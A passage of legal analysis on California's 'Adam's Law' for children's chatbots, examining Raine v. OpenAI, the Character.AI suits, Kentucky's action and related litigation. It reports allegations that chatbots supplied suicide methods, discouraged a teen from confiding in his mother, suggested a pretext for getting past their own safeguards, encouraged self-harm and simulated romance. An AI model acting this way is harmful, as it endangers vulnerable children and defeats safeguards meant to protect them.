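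These documents are much weaker evidence of causation. The company could argue that the girl would have ignored a referral, and the family would then need evidence about her, such as earlier occasions when she accepted help.

A prosecutor could use the same records in a penalty suit. If the fault affected 9,000 children, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $45 million if it was negligent and $135 million if it was intentional. The manager's reply could therefore be the most important document in the case. It would support the lower figure if the manager wrote that the existing checks seemed adequate, and the higher one if the manager admitted that the chatbot did not comply with the law.

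The girl's case would be much harder to win if the company had added the check before release and reduced the failures from 72 to 4 in a repeat of the test. Her conversation might then be one of the 1% in which a carefully tested safeguard failed. Her lawyers could argue that if children mentioned self-harm in 200,000 long conversations a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 missed referrals. The jury would have to decide whether the company should have done more about them.

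## Raine v. OpenAI and the other ChatGPT suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four and a half months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Everything they describe happened before California had a chatbot law in force, so they rely on older rules about defective products, negligence and unfair business practices. Adam's Law is unlikely to apply retroactively, but the family's allegations are detailed enough to show which of its duties might have made a difference.

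The Raines filed their *Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco Superior Court, for themselves and as Adam's successors. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, names as defendants three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. A suit under Adam's Law would probably have fewer defendants, because a family may sue only the operator. It would be hard to argue that an investor makes ChatGPT available to users, and only slightly easier to argue that Altman does.

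### What the family alleges

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about anxiety and a loss of feeling, and in December he mentioned suicide. His parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes alongside details of crisis services. They say it continued the conversation after he reported several suicide attempts in March and April, advised him not to confide in his mother, and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that on his last night it discussed his preparations with him instead of ending the conversation. He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents learned of the chats only when they searched his devices.

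According to the complaint, Adam used ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, often past two in the morning. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, software that scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with above 50% confidence and 23 with above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But the system gave a risk score of zero to his final photograph, which showed his preparations.

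The family's lawyers present these scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems tracked at the time. OpenAI might answer that the lawyers obtained them later by running the chats through the same software. The scores would then show what the company could have detected, which is weaker evidence of what it knew.

Much of the complaint concerns decisions OpenAI made before Adam's crisis. His parents say the company squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. They also object to changes in OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. From 2022 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 it replaced those rules with the Model Spec, in which it instructed ChatGPT to help distressed users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In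 February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking care in risky situations.

The family describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote is narrower. In the later versions, OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT to offer crisis resources where appropriate, and in the 2025 version it instructed ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. A jury might therefore see the change as a debatable judgment about how to treat distressed people, many of whom could feel abandoned by a flat refusal.

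The evidence about long conversations seems more damaging. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-4o had a perfect score on refusing self-harm instructions when testers apparently asked one question at a time, but its score fell to 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Adam had long conversations with ChatGPT, but the post does not establish when the company discovered the problem.

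The suit has seven causes of action. Two are for strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and two are for negligence. In each pair, one claim concerns ChatGPT's design and the other a failure to warn about its dangers. The other three are for violation of the Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death and survival. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* reports that the parents want unspecified damages and an order requiring safeguards such as age verification for all users.

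Adam's Law gives the plaintiffs only part of what they have asked for. It does not require a parent's consent before a teenager opens an account, a safeguard the amended complaint treats as essential. It also does not require a chatbot to stop talking when a child raises suicide.

### OpenAI's defences and the family's replies

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that OpenAI relied on his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people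 he trusted. The company presumably wants to show that his death had causes outside the chats.

The number of referrals is limited evidence because the family's central complaint is about what ChatGPT wrote after them. Also, even if each of 100 referrals had followed a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages would have received none. But one referral might reasonably cover several messages in the same conversation, and some flags may have been false alarms.

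OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam broke its rules, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer, citing the Guardian, quotes the company's argument that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" at least contributed to the harm. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company also invoked limits on its liability.

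The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). He also pointed to the changes in the Model Spec and to Adam's last hours, according to Malik. OpenAI will have particular trouble calling the use unforeseeable, because it had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users.

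The two sides also disagree about how representative the published chats are. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision about the rest. That the family is willing to open most of the record suggests they do not expect the wider context to hurt them.

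### Where the case stands

On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered *Raine* coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 and notes that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. Under coordination, one judge manages the exchange of evidence and decides shared legal questions, but each family keeps its own claims.

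Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and will proceed together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Murphy paused them until a trial judge could be appointed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) said that the company expected the appointment within days and that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more suits.

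Whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question in late 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco waiting for an answer. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a trial date, verdict or settlement in *Raine*. A ruling on causation could also affect suits under Adam's Law, where families will face much the same question.

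### The other suits and the ages of the users

On 6 November 2025 two advocacy groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, announced seven more suits over ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises these seven and *Raine*, drawing on the plaintiffs' request for coordination. Five of the eight concern deaths, but only two of the users were minors.

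| User | Age | Alleged harm | Would Adam's Law protect a user in this position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death | Yes |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | Doubtful, because he lived in Georgia |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | No |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death | No |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death | No |
| Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks | Adults | Psychological harm | No |

Lacey's case raises the question of whether the statute covers children outside California. Section 21816(b) refers to "a child" without specifying where the child lives, and OpenAI qualifies as an operator because it offers ChatGPT to users in California. A family in Georgia could argue that this is enough, especially since OpenAI makes its design decisions in San Francisco. But California courts presume that the state's laws do not govern events elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California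 Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, even though their employer was based in California. A court could similarly decide that the harm from a missing time limit occurs where the child is, which would leave the Georgia family to sue under general injury law.

Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, and that he died after a conversation of about four hours in which it romanticised suicide (McGuireWoods, 2025). If a 17-year-old Californian had the same conversation in 2028, it would exceed the default session limit by about three hours. The limit would not apply to a 23-year-old like Shamblin, who also died too early for a claim under SB 243.

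Daily Journal reports that the coordinated cases also include one over a murder-suicide by an adult user, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Four of the eight suits in the plaintiffs' request plead negligence per se, the theory that breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence.

More suits followed in 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state complaints and five private ones from a single week in October. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text.

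On 16 October Tech Justice Law announced three of the private suits, all in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Adam's Law would give a child of that age the stricter protections on memory and parental blocking that it sets for children under 16.

### The Raine allegations after July 2027

Suppose the events in *Raine* happened three years later. A 16-year-old in California starts using ChatGPT for homework in September 2027 and dies in April 2028. His parents sue on his behalf under section 21816(b). Death is physical harm, so they need not meet the thresholds for financial or emotional harm. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, they must prove a breach of at least one of the first five paragraphs of section 21812(d).

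OpenAI might argue that the boy's phone had identified him as an adult. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. A similar record in 2027 could be the clear and convincing information that overrides an age signal.

#### The crisis protocol

The allegations closely fit paragraph (1), which requires a protocol to mitigate any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide to a child. The family would cite replies that affirmed the boy's plans. OpenAI would answer that it had a documented protocol and that ChatGPT gave more than 100 referrals. That might satisfy the paragraph's referral requirement but not necessarily the broader duty, because if a chatbot gives a hotline number and then encourages suicide, its protocol has arguably not mitigated the risk.

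An operator must do more than make a referral once it "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat. The statute does not specify whether a software score can count as a determination. The family would point to 23 messages with scores above 90%, and OpenAI could reply that a score only flags a message for review. On that reading, an operator could avoid the duty by never having anyone review the flagged messages. A court would have reason to prevent this, perhaps by holding that a protocol is inadequate if it has no means of reaching a determination.

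Even after a determination, OpenAI could comply by giving the boy streamlined access to a crisis line instead of notifying a linked parent. The June 2026 draft was stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft's default was to notify a linked parent within 12 hours once the account showed a substantial risk of harm. The flagged messages might have triggered that notice months before the death.

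The parents would still have to prove that a better protocol would probably have saved him. The 100 referrals help OpenAI because they suggest that another phone number would have changed little. The family could respond that a button connecting him directly to a counsellor differs from a number he has to call, and that an alert to his parents would have differed even more.

Section 21812.5 might also have required an alert. It applies when an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". If the quoted phrase describes how the operator learned of the harm, Adam's messages about an attempt could be enough, provided that OpenAI knew what was in them. He reported his first attempt almost three weeks before he died. However, only a prosecutor could sue over a breach of this section.

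#### Reminders and protective features

Paragraph (2) requires usage reminders and other protective features that relate to the child safety risks an operator has identified. The allegations about long, late-night conversations fit this requirement well. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so it would have difficulty denying in 2027 that it had identified that risk. It would have to show what it built in response, such as a new safety check after a certain number of messages.

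OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had such a feature, even an imperfect one, because the paragraph requires only features "reasonably related" to the risk. If it had none, the breach would be fairly clear. The family would then need an expert to show that a workable feature would have prevented the most dangerous replies. A claim based only on missing break reminders would be much weaker, since a boy in that condition could dismiss them.

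#### Time limits and memory

A breach of paragraph (3) would be the easiest to prove. Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day, which is 1.7 hours over the default daily limit. Time spent on homework counts towards that limit because the statute covers all time spent chatting with the operator's companion chatbots. OpenAI would have little defense against usage logs like these unless a parent had raised the limit.

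Memory is less straightforward because Adam's age brings in the exception for users aged 16 and 17. The complaint alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default and that ChatGPT built a detailed psychological profile of Adam. To rely on the exception, OpenAI would have to show that its guardrails were effective, and it would probably repeat its argument that memory helps ChatGPT detect a worsening pattern. The family would answer that, on the facts alleged, months of stored warnings changed nothing.

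The claim about time is weakest on causation. The daily limit would have cut Adam's use almost in half, and his parents could argue that this would have made him less dependent on ChatGPT. But his last exchange was before dawn. If the two-hour allowance resets at midnight, a child could start a new day's allowance just when he is most at risk. The statute sets no night-time curfew and does not say how long a child must wait between one-hour sessions.

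#### The notice that ChatGPT is an AI

Paragraph (4) would add little. Adam's parents say that ChatGPT's human-like language led him to believe he had a genuine emotional bond with it, but they do not say he thought it was a person. OpenAI could argue that he already knew he was talking to an AI without periodic notices. The family would need evidence that repeated reminders weaken such attachments, and even then they would struggle to connect a missing notice to his death.

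#### Harmful replies

Most of the alleged conversations fall under paragraph (5), which requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour. The allegations match at least five of them:

- encouraging self-harm or drinking;
- discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult;
- claiming a special understanding of the child;
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
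- praising the child excessively.

For the second, the family could cite ChatGPT's alleged advice that Adam not confide in his mother. For the third, they could cite its reply that his brother had met only the version of Adam that he let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything.

OpenAI would defend its precautions as a whole, and could point to ChatGPT's training, its moderation software and its written rule against encouraging self-harm. It might add that Adam got around the safeguards by giving a false reason for some of his questions, though his parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the reason. The family would cite the test results for long conversations and compare ChatGPT's rules on suicide with its handling of copyright. According to the complaint, ChatGPT firmly refused requests for copyrighted text, while the rules on suicide required it only to take care. If so, OpenAI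 will have trouble convincing a jury that it could do no more to protect a suicidal child.

This is probably the family's best claim. A breach of paragraph (5) is harder to prove than a missing time limit, but the harmful replies are much more closely connected to the boy's death. OpenAI would still rely on his earlier suicidal thoughts, but those would not defeat the claim if the replies were a substantial factor in his death. The transcripts would be the main evidence on both sides.

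OpenAI's terms of use would probably help it less under Adam's Law than in Raine. Under California's Civil Code, a private agreement cannot override a law established for a public reason, and a child safety statute seems a clear example. It would also be strange if a company could avoid a duty to protect suicidal children by requiring them to agree not to discuss suicide.

### What OpenAI has changed for teenagers

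OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In January 2026 it began predicting users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. ChatGPT applies teenage protections to accounts that probably belong to someone under 18, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age.

The changes cover much of the same ground as Adam's Law, but the original controls left more for parents to do.

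| Adam's Law | OpenAI's measures when it introduced them |
|---|---|
| Limits of one hour a session and two hours a day by default | Parents could set quiet hours, but there was no default cap on total time |
| Memory off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | Parents could switch memory off |
| Protective defaults stay in place if no parent links an account | Parents' settings worked only on linked accounts, and a teenager could unlink, though the parent would be told |
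| In an imminent crisis, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line | Alerts to linked parents when reviewers saw signs of acute distress |
| Age from the device's signal, or another reasonable method if there is none | Age prediction based on the account and its use |

The Raines' lawyers call the parental controls superficial. They object that parents have to find the controls and turn them on, and they cite a Washington Post reporter who bypassed them in minutes. They also say that the system does not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in February 2026 that parents receive safety notifications. Both accounts may be partly right, since a teenager could mention self-harm without showing the signs of acute distress that trigger an alert, and parents who have not linked an account receive no alerts.

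OpenAI already provides alerts that Adam's Law leaves optional, but it would need larger changes to meet the default time limits. It will also have to request the age signal from a user's phone, however good its own age predictions are. Those predictions could still help catch errors in the signal. If a phone indicates an adult but months of chats about homework and school suggest a 14-year-old, OpenAI may have the clear and convincing information that requires it to treat the user as a child.

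## The suits against Character.AI

Judges in the ChatGPT cases have not yet ruled on whether a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a child. A federal judge in Florida addressed part of that question in May 2025, in a suit against the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional or celebrity characters. Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her case and four others settled before trial.

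### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's claims

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. According to his mother, he became withdrawn and gave up basketball, and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and messaged a character he loved, saying he could come home to her right away. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he died about an hour later.

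Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, but Google declined to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start the company. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both men.

### What the judge decided and what she left open

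Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

| Issue | Ruling in May 2025 | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chatbot's replies protected speech? | Conway was "not prepared" to say so "at this stage" | The whole question |
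| Can the company invoke its users' right to receive speech? | Yes | Whether the replies are speech |
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it | Whether the design was defective and caused the death |
| Did the defendants owe Sewell a duty of care? | Yes, on the facts alleged | Whether they breached it |
| Can Google be liable? | Yes, as the maker of a component and for aiding the company, if the allegations are true | What Google contributed and knew |
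| Can a Florida court hear claims against the founders? | Conway refused to dismiss them for now | They could ask again after 90 days |
| Negligence per se, based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children | Could proceed | Whether written role-play breaks that law |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed for good | Nothing |

Claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment also survived.

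The product ruling matters because strict liability applies only to products, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which Lyft's app allegedly distracted one of its drivers and caused a crash. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not any ideas it expressed. Garcia likewise complained that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to report problems or filter out indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

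Goldman, a law professor and persistent critic of such suits, calls this distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strongest for a character that professes love, since its warmth is a design choice expressed in words, and weaker for a missing age check or reporting button, which a court can assess without reading any chats. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks, so an app without one cannot be defective. That argument became harder to make a month later, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic websites.

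The defendants compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that they had not explained how the app resembled them, or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that generates a chatbot's text.) She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice of its own when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

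Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because speech consists of words strung together. He thinks she could have asked who was speaking, but not whether there was speech. He also points out that Barrett was writing only for herself. Conway's wording allows a different answer on a fuller record, so the order is weak authority for the view that the Constitution does not protect chatbot replies. The order also does not mention Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

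The ruling on duty may be the most useful to other families. Florida law does not normally make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide, with exceptions such as a hospital that has custody of a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its chatbot was enough to create a duty, but Conway found no legal authority for that. She accepted a simpler argument, that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

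Whether Google could be liable depended on how closely it had worked with Character.AI. Conway said it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and supplied computing services suited to the company's needs. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any firm that licenses a model strictly liable for what others build with it. Adam's Law is narrower. A firm that only supplies a model is probably not an operator, because it does not obviously make the finished chatbot available to users.

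Character Technologies and Google asked to appeal immediately. Conway refused in July 2025, partly because the case would go forward even if they won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), so no higher court reviewed her order. The order applies Florida law and does not bind California judges, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

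Under Adam's Law, a family in Garcia's position would not need to show that the app was a product, because section 21812(d) imposes its duties directly on the operator. The chatbot also allegedly simulated romantic interest in Sewell and claimed to be human, which would be two of the 14 behaviours in section 21812(d)(5). The operator could still raise the free speech defence, which might be stronger against a statute that lists things a chatbot should not say.

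### The settlements

The parties disclosed their agreement on 7 January 2026. ABC 17 News reports that it covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as one "in principle". *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit.

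The deal seems to have taken much longer to finish. In February an Orlando law firm demanded a share of the fees and complained that nobody had told it about the deal, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the final dismissal to October.

The settlement also left open whether the founders should remain in the case. One of them had asked the court again in August 2025 to dismiss him, saying he had never done business in Florida. Garcia responded in December that the founder had controlled Character.AI so completely that the court should treat him and the company as one. The parties settled a month later.

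One of the other settled cases evidently concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who also died by suicide. Her family sued in September 2025, less than four months before the settlement. Because the terms are secret, none of these cases shows what a court or jury would award for a child's death.

### Arbitration in the Texas case

Two Texas families sued in December 2024 on behalf of children identified only by their initials. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), they pleaded strict liability, negligence and violations of Texas's deceptive trade practices law. The defendants asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration, and Judge Roy Payne agreed in April 2025. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) reports that he gave his reasons orally, so the short written order does not explain them.

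One family then won a partial award from the arbitrator, who found that the child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. The family asked to return to court (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025)), and in October the court let the child's strict liability and negligence claims resume (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)).

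The arbitration clause delayed the family's case by about six months, although it turned out not to cover their claims. That delay is modest for parents seeking compensation for a serious injury, but it could discourage a family with a small claim. The award is little help to other families because it depended on one company's wording. An operator can redraft its terms to cover claims under Adam's Law expressly, and families would then have to rely on a minor's right to cancel a contract. Garcia had cancelled any contract between her son and the defendants, but Conway did not have to decide whether that would defeat an arbitration clause.

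Parents who sue in California over their own loss may find it easier to avoid arbitration. In *Avila v. Southern California Specialty Care* (2018), a man had signed an arbitration agreement on his father's behalf, and the Court of Appeal held that it did not bind him when he sued for his own loss after his father died. A parent who never accepted a chatbot's terms could make the same argument in a wrongful death suit, even if the child's own claims had to go to arbitration.

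### Kentucky's suit and other state action

Kentucky's Attorney General, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the families' settlement became public. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot.

Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. It also alleges that some chatbots imitated characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and that others presented themselves as doctors or therapists (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). An unredacted version of the complaint, which emerged in October, describes conversations from 2025 in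 which chatbots allegedly told users to starve themselves and called one user a "whale" (Oberoi, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour after the company added safeguards.

Two of the five counts are based on Kentucky's general consumer protection law, one for deceptive and unfair practices and the other for exploiting children's data. A third is under the state's new data privacy act, which requires a parent's consent before a company processes the data of a child it knows to be under 13. That act had been in force for only a week, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* notes that this was the Attorney General's first suit under it. The other two are based on other data statutes, the state constitution and unjust enrichment.

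| | Kentucky's suit | A penalty suit under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | The company misled the public and treated children unfairly | The operator failed to provide a required protection |
| Fault needed for a penalty | Wilful violation | Negligence or intent |
| Maximum penalty | $2,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
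| Defendants | The company and its founders | The operator |
| Other money | The company's profits from the practices | Attorney's fees, and perhaps profits as "other relief" |

Kentucky's consumer law caps the penalty at $2,000 per violation, though Legal Reader describes that figure as the minimum. If a wilful practice affected 5,000 children and the court counted one violation for each, Kentucky could seek $10 million. A California prosecutor could seek $75 million for one intentional violation affecting the same number of children. If the violation were negligent, California could seek $25 million and Kentucky could seek no penalty.

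The difference in what each state must prove may matter just as much. Kentucky has to show what the company told the public, or persuade a judge that the company's conduct was unfair. Under Adam's Law, a missing session limit would itself be a breach. But Kentucky's approach does not require a chatbot statute, and California can already use it under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bloomberg Government's commentary *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states could adapt Kentucky's theories to their own laws. At least the general approach has spread. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its consumer protection and children's online safety laws, according to Bot Mutiny, and eight more states sued the company in October 2026. Several states, including Illinois, had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia sued, according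 to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on Kentucky's allegations. When the state sued, Character.AI told the Kentucky Lantern that it was reviewing the allegations and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for users under 18.

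### What a penalty is worth against a bankrupt company

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). It owed more than $50 million, and Disney had made an opening bid of $20 million for some of its assets (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Jones reports a second opening bid, for the assets Disney did not want, in which the bidder would pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities.

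A large maximum penalty may mean little if the company cannot pay it. One negligent violation of Adam's Law affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million, well above the cash in both opening bids. Federal bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit to enforce its laws, but the state cannot collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy and may receive only a fraction of it. A family's injury suit normally stops when the company files for bankruptcy. An early injunction against a small operator may therefore protect children better than a penalty several years later.

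Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which announced a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. If the court agreed, a buyer might avoid liability for past harm. But a buyer that ran the app in California after July 2027 would itself be an operator and would be liable for its own breaches.

Attorneys general from 41 states, including California, and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They also want the court to exclude AI models trained on sensitive data. In a similar auction after July 2027, California could also cite section 21813's ban on selling children's personal information. The seller might respond that transferring a whole business differs from selling data.

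### When a child gets into an adults-only service

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 24 November. Excluding children is also the main way an operator can reduce its exposure under Adam's Law, because an adults-only operator has to do little more than check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Character.AI's ban might not have been enough, because it closed only one feature, and teenagers could keep their accounts and use other parts of the app. If one of those parts met the definition of a companion chatbot, the company would still be allowing children to use one. A story in which a character replies freely to whatever the reader types would probably meet the definition, while a story in which the reader picks from fixed options probably would not.

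An operator that bans all children will still miss some of them. Whether it owes those children the law's protections depends on section 21810.5(j), under which most duties bind only an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined". That phrase can be read in at least three ways.

Operators would like their own policies to decide whether they allow child users, but a company could then avoid nearly every duty by writing "adults only" in its terms, even if half its users were 15. A family might argue instead that an operator allows child users whenever a child is in fact using the chatbot. A single undetected teenager would then trigger all the duties, and the lighter treatment of adults-only services would be almost worthless.

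The third reading fits the statute's words best. Under it, an operator escapes the duties to children if it has genuinely determined the user's age and acts on the result. The main objection is that only prosecutors can enforce section 21811, the duty to determine ages, and this reading would let a family challenge a poor age check indirectly. A court might accept this where the check was a sham, but hesitate where the operator had used a respectable method that performed badly.

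Under the third reading, the result for a 15-year-old who is harmed would depend on how she got in.

| How she got in | Her family's claim under Adam's Law | A prosecutor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone's age signal wrongly identified her as an adult, and the operator had no reason to doubt it | Probably none | Probably none |
| She typed a false birth date on a website that made no other check | Arguable | Breach of section 21811 |
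| The operator learned her age and let her stay | Strong | Breach of section 21811 and probably of the duties to child users |

The second case resembles Kentucky's allegations about Character.AI before late 2025, when the app relied on whatever birth date a user entered. Kentucky also alleges that the company's newer checks do not work, but only "on information and belief", meaning it does not yet have direct proof.

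The third case will probably produce most of the disputes, because children tend to reveal their ages. A girl might mention her ninth-grade teacher, or ask for help with a card for her fifteenth birthday. One remark like this could be a joke or part of a role-play, but it would be hard to dismiss 60 of them over three months that way. An operator that scans chats for signs of self-harm would also have trouble arguing that it could not look for signs of age.

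A family would have less evidence against an adults-only operator than against one that admits teenagers, because an adults-only operator does not have to prepare the child safety records that would show what it knew. The family would have the public description of the age checks, the girl's chats, and whatever it could obtain in discovery about how many minors the operator had found and removed.

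An operator that excludes children can also readmit them later. The attorneys general objected in the bankruptcy that Character.AI's restrictions were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Adam's Law does not stop a buyer from readmitting teenagers, but a buyer that did so after July 2027 would have to provide every protection in section 21812(d).

An operator that bans children can still be liable under other laws. A 15-year-old who got past a careful age check could sue under SB 243 if the operator had no self-harm protocol and she was injured as a result. She could also sue for negligence or over a defective product. Conway included the failure to confirm users' ages among the alleged design defects in Character.AI, so an adults-only operator with a weak age check could face the same claim that Garcia brought.

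## Adam's Law in negligence and product liability suits

A family that sues over a chatbot after July 2027 will probably bring several claims together. Section 21817 permits this by making the remedies in Adam's Law cumulative to those in other laws. Parents could sue under Adam's Law over a missing crisis protocol and add claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and, if the child has died, wrongful death.

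The family cannot collect twice for the same loss. In *Tavaglione v. Billings* (1993), the California Supreme Court limited a plaintiff to one recovery for each item of damage, no matter how many legal theories support it.

### Why families would plead both

Only an operator can owe damages under section 21816(b) of Adam's Law. Under negligence law, which predates the statute, a founder or the company that supplied the underlying model might also be liable.

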